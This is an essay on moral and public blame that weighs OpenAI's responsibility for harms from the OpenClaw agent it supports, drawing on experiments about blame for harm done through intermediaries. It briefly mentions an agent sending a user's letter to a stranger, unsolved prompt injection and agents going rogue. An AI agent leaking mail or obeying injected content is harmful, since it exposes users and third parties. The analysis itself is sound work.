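The firms in Ringleb and Wiggins's theory, however, get rid of hazardous work they would otherwise do themselves, whereas OpenAI hired a developer who had already built OpenClaw outside the company. Hiring Steinberger gave Ben a possible claim against OpenAI as an employer, which he wouldn't have had in January 2026. OpenAI also kept supplying the model, the role that exposes it most to liability. A company that mainly wanted to avoid liability would probably have sold model access to OpenClaw's users and had no dealings with Steinberger.

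OpenClaw Enterprise is a closer match because OpenAI started that edition. But it has stronger protections, which makes it an odd choice for a company trying to get rid of its most dangerous work. OpenAI also gains outside help with the code and a chance that other companies will adopt it. The comparison with Ringleb and Wiggins would fit much better if a lab built an assistant with loose defaults, gave it to a foundation with little money or insurance, and kept selling the model that most of its users needed.

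## Why indirect involvement can attract less blame

Ben, whose letter Anna's agent sent to a stranger, may have no legal claim against OpenAI, but he and anyone who read about the incident could still blame the company. The harm a lab causes, its moral responsibility for that harm, and the blame it receives are separate things.

Suppose a lab publishes an assistant that causes 1,000 serious incidents a year. If the lab hands the assistant to a foundation, keeps paying for it and changes nothing else, the assistant will still cause 1,000 incidents a year. The lab is probably about as responsible as before, since it knows just as much and pays for the same things. But fewer people may complain to the lab or cancel their subscriptions. Psychologists and economists have tested in experiments whether people respond this way.

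### Harm done through another company

In 2005 the drug maker Merck sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, but kept making them. Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) based several experiments on this case.

In one experiment, 150 people recruited online read about a company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. Some read that the company raised the price to $9. Others read that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. People then rated how unethical the original company's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave it 6.85 when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, even though patients paid more after the sale. A third group saw both versions side by side and judged the sale to be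 worse. The researchers found the same reversal in scenarios about contaminated land (165 people) and a polluting power plant (69 people).

People may go easier on a seller because they assume it didn't know what the buyer would do, or couldn't control it. To test this, Paharia and colleagues set the final price at $9 in every version and varied what the company knew and controlled. They showed 518 Kentucky residents one version each, and asked 43 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to rate all four:

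| What the company did | Rating by people who saw one version | Rating by people who saw all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the rights, knowing the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another company to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who could compare the versions treated a company that knew what would happen almost the same as one that raised the price itself. People who saw only one version were more lenient, even when the company had arranged the whole thing. So most people seem to agree on reflection that acting through somebody else doesn't excuse a company that knows the result, but they don't apply this when they see only a single case, which is what news stories usually present.

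Suggesting a motive also affects ratings. In another experiment, 142 people read that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad press. Those who read this before giving their rating gave an average of 5.42, compared with 4.40 for those who read it afterwards. A reporter could suggest such a motive in one sentence.

### Whom people punish when money is at stake

Ratings are free to give, so economists have also studied blame in games with real money. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the first and second players 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. The first player could also make the second player decide. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

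In the main version, with 144 students, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a first player who chose the unfair split personally. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, receivers took 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. The first players seem to have expected this, since 17% of them delegated when receivers couldn't punish them and 56% did when receivers could. When other students played ten rounds, receivers didn't get harsher towards players who delegated, and delegation became more common.

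Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad outcome. In the main version, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split, compared with 40% of those in which the first player delegated. Delegating therefore raised the chance by about one percentage point, and a second player who then chose the unfair split raised it from 40% to 100%. If receivers had known these frequencies, the measure would have assigned the first player about 2% of the responsibility. In fact, about 25% of the points that receivers took from the two players came from the first player. The measure still predicted punishment better across the experiments than unequal outcomes or unkind intentions did. It would assign little responsibility to a lab that starts funding a tool everyone can already download.

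Some leniency is reasonable in this game, because the second player could have chosen the fair split. But *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* found that people punished delegators less even when delegating ruled out a fair result. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) also found a reduction, though a much smaller one. In that experiment, 64 people took turns in each role. A player with $10 to share could keep it all or charge a buyer $10 for the right to divide it, which left nothing to share. Observers took an average of $5.22 from players who kept the money and $4.30 from those who sold the right. In a variant where someone took money from the receiver, using an intermediary made no reliable difference, so the effect probably depends on how people see the transaction.

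Indirect involvement may also change what people are willing to do. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often close to nothing. One explanation is that the person hiring feels less responsible, while the agent feels they are just following orders. If something similar happens at a lab, its staff could accept risks in a project they support that they would reject in their own product.

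None of these experiments quite matches OpenAI's position. In each one, the first party starts with the drug, the land or the money and passes the decision to someone else, but Steinberger had published OpenClaw before OpenAI got involved.

### When customers blame a company for its suppliers

Studies of supply chains find that people often blame companies for what their independent suppliers do. *The Moral Boundary of the Firm* (Vandenbergh, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports three surveys with a total of 2,400 respondents. Respondents were told that the buying company had not agreed to take on its suppliers' liabilities, but they still blamed it for its suppliers' air pollution and, to a lesser extent, for pollution by those suppliers' own suppliers. They blamed the company more if it had more control over the supplier. But the blame had little effect on whether they intended to buy the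 company's products.

Other studies found larger effects on customers. Hoffmann, Yin and Hoffmann (2020), in *Chain of Blame*, concluded that a supplier's hypocrisy damages the buying company's reputation and makes people more inclined to boycott it. Frank Germann and colleagues found that people who blamed a shop or manufacturer more also tended to demand more compensation from it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Consumers blame both manufacturer and retailer when products fail, study shows* (2021).

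The supply-chain findings are consistent with the delegation experiments because the two make different comparisons. Paharia and colleagues compared acting through someone else with acting directly, while the supply-chain studies mostly tested whether the company receives any blame at all. In the Zurich experiment, receivers took less from a first player who delegated than from one who chose the unfair split directly. But they still took 1.31 points from the delegator when the second player chose the unfair split, compared with 0.24 when the second player chose the fair one. A lab that funds a risky tool should therefore expect less blame than if it had published the tool, but more than if it had not been involved.

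Hartmann, Forkmann and colleagues (2022), in *A consumer perspective on managing the consequences of chain liability*, found that when a company took several substantial steps in response to a supplier's wrongdoing, people became more willing to buy from it again, but not as willing as before the incident. According to *Dynamic attribution in chain liability* (2025), monitoring the supplier and making restitution each increased forgiveness, but they worked less well together.

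### How much blame is likely to reach OpenAI

The table applies these findings to OpenClaw. The last column is inference, since none of the studies asked about OpenAI or about open-source software.

| What may carry blame to a company | Evidence | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Visible control | Vandenbergh and colleagues found more blame for buyers with more control | Its employee makes the technical decisions, but an independent foundation looks after the project |
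| Knowing the risk | Paharia and colleagues found that knowledge removed the leniency when people compared cases | It had conceded two months before the hire that prompt injection may never be fully solved |
| Gain | In Coffman's game, observers took $1.44 from players who sold for $6 and $3.45 from those who sold for $9, when the receiver got nothing either way | It sells model use to OpenClaw's users, which few victims would notice |
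| A well-known name | None of these experiments tests this separately | Most people have heard of ChatGPT, but the tool has its own name |

The evidence on gain is a little ambiguous, because a higher price also left the buyer with less to share. Knowledge counts most clearly against OpenAI. Control and gain are also real, but outsiders can't easily see them. That could change quickly if a court case revealed messages in which OpenAI's managers discussed OpenClaw's default settings.

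Steinberger may be more like a sponsored online influencer than a supplier. Nanni, Ulqinaku and Giannetti point out that in a traditional endorsement, the company controls the message and it's usually clear whom to blame. A company that works with an influencer gives up much of that control, and the two create the content together. If something goes wrong, people have to work out who did what. OpenAI and Steinberger have a similar arrangement, except that he is also on OpenAI's payroll.

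The reaction after February 2026 mostly fits these expectations. In the week of the hire, Roytburg reported criticism that OpenClaw was "selling out" by going to OpenAI so quickly. The same article mentioned experts' warnings that agents could go rogue, but didn't connect that danger to OpenAI's decision to support an agent. When The Register attacked the security of version 2.0 in August, the headline on ClawBeat's summary still named OpenClaw and not OpenAI.

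flyingpenguin went further, four days after Steinberger joined OpenAI. The post mainly blamed him for the weak design, but it also criticised OpenAI and Meta for competing to hire him without apparently asking "where are the basic controls?" The critic couldn't have known what the companies asked in private. Still, the complaint is about what OpenAI should have known and demanded, which is close to how people in Paharia and colleagues' experiments reasoned when they compared cases.

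A few articles can't show how the public assigns blame, and OpenClaw hasn't yet caused a disaster that would test this. OpenAI was sued over the Hugging Face breach and apparently not over OpenClaw, but the harms were different, so this is only weak evidence that the foundation protects OpenAI from blame.

In 2025 OpenAI required people to watch Operator whenever it worked on their email. A year later it was supporting a tool that reads email unattended, with no sandbox unless the user turns one on. If a major leak happened and a journalist reported those two facts together, readers would be like the people who saw all the versions of the drug story, and much of their leniency would probably disappear.

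### Whether OpenAI is answerable for the harm

Public reactions don't settle whether OpenAI deserves blame. The moral case against it goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI knew that OpenClaw exposed its users, and the people who write to them, to serious risks.
2. By hiring the developer and supporting the project, OpenAI helped OpenClaw reach more people or last longer than it otherwise would have.
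3. OpenAI gained from this, through model sales and through what Steinberger knew.
4. OpenAI could have asked for safer defaults in return for its support, at little cost to itself.
5. Anyone who knowingly helps to expose others to a serious risk, gains from it and could cheaply reduce it shares responsibility for the harm that follows.
6. OpenAI therefore shares responsibility for some of the harm OpenClaw does.

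For comparison, a fuel company might pay the driver of a free bus that has bad brakes, and also sell him the diesel. If the bus hit a pedestrian, most people would mainly blame the driver, but they would also give the company some of the blame.

Steps 1 and 3 are well supported. Step 2 is likely, though nobody can say how many users OpenAI's support added. Step 4 is less certain because neither side has published the terms of the hire, and OpenAI may have asked for changes without getting them.

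The argument doesn't establish how large OpenAI's share of the blame is, and a large share for Steinberger wouldn't necessarily make OpenAI's smaller. If two people plan a burglary together, for example, each can be fully to blame. Paharia and colleagues suggest that people may judge indirect harm less harshly partly because they think of blame as a fixed amount to divide up.

OpenAI's support may have added little risk, because OpenClaw was already popular and free to copy. This is a good defence if a leak in March affected someone who had installed OpenClaw in January. It is weaker for people who started using it after version 2.0 made installation easier, because OpenAI's support helped make that version possible.

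The objection also assumes that people are responsible only for harm they could have prevented. On that assumption, if five labs release the same tool when one release would have done all the harm, none of them is responsible, which seems wrong. People who accept the assumption won't blame OpenAI for leaks that would have happened anyway, but people who think contributing to a harm is enough will hold it partly responsible. This is probably the main disagreement behind the argument, and better data about OpenClaw wouldn't resolve it.

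OpenAI can also say that its support makes OpenClaw safer. Its involvement reduces total harm if the audit and the scanner prevent more incidents than the additional users cause, but nobody has published the incident counts needed to check this. The critic flyingpenguin warns that users trust an expensive model and give it more access. This is an example of the Peltzman effect, named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers with seat belts took more risks and so cancelled out the benefit. A famous backer or a published audit could also make users less careful, although the effect would have to be very strong to cancel out fixes to real flaws.

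Even a net benefit wouldn't excuse every remaining harm. A surgeon who saves hundreds of patients is still answerable for carelessly injuring one. OpenAI's responsibility for the harm that remains depends on whether it could easily have prevented it. For example, turning on the sandbox by default seems a modest burden compared with a stolen mailbox.

The last common objection is that users choose to run OpenClaw. Like the earlier argument from user freedom, this applies to Anna's own files if she understood the settings she accepted, but it doesn't apply to Ben's letter.

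### Whether being able to help creates a duty

Being able to make OpenClaw safer does not by itself create a duty to do so. Anthropic, Google and dozens of security firms have the engineers to do it, and if ability were enough, they would all have to fix OpenClaw and every other popular program with dangerous defaults. That would be too demanding, though many people would accept a narrower duty to prevent serious harm when doing so takes almost no effort or money.

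OpenAI employs the developer who decides on the defaults, earns money when people run the agent, and knows from its own use which protections work. Each of these is a reason to expect more of OpenAI than of a stranger with the same skills. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which build products on OpenClaw, have a similar but probably weaker duty, because neither employs that developer.

A duty to help would plausibly cover cheap and obvious steps, such as paying for work to make the sandbox less of a nuisance or telling new users in plain words what their agent can access. OpenAI has already done more than this in some areas, including the audit. The duty would not extend to making OpenClaw safe, which nobody can do while prompt injection remains unsolved.

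Public blame may discourage a lab from becoming more directly involved. Vandenbergh and colleagues note that if blame rises with control, a company that tries and fails to control its suppliers may be worse off than one that never tried. Coffman found that people also reward charitable giving less when it is indirect, so OpenAI could get little praise for security work that appears under the foundation's name. A lab concerned only with its reputation might therefore give money and stay out of the project's decisions.

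OpenAI also has a better reason to keep its distance. A donor that dictates OpenClaw's settings could later dictate which lab's models those settings favour. OpenAI could avoid most of this problem by attaching a public condition to part of its funding, for example that the foundation test the sandbox as the default and publish the results. The foundation could refuse that part of the money, and everyone could see what OpenAI had asked for.
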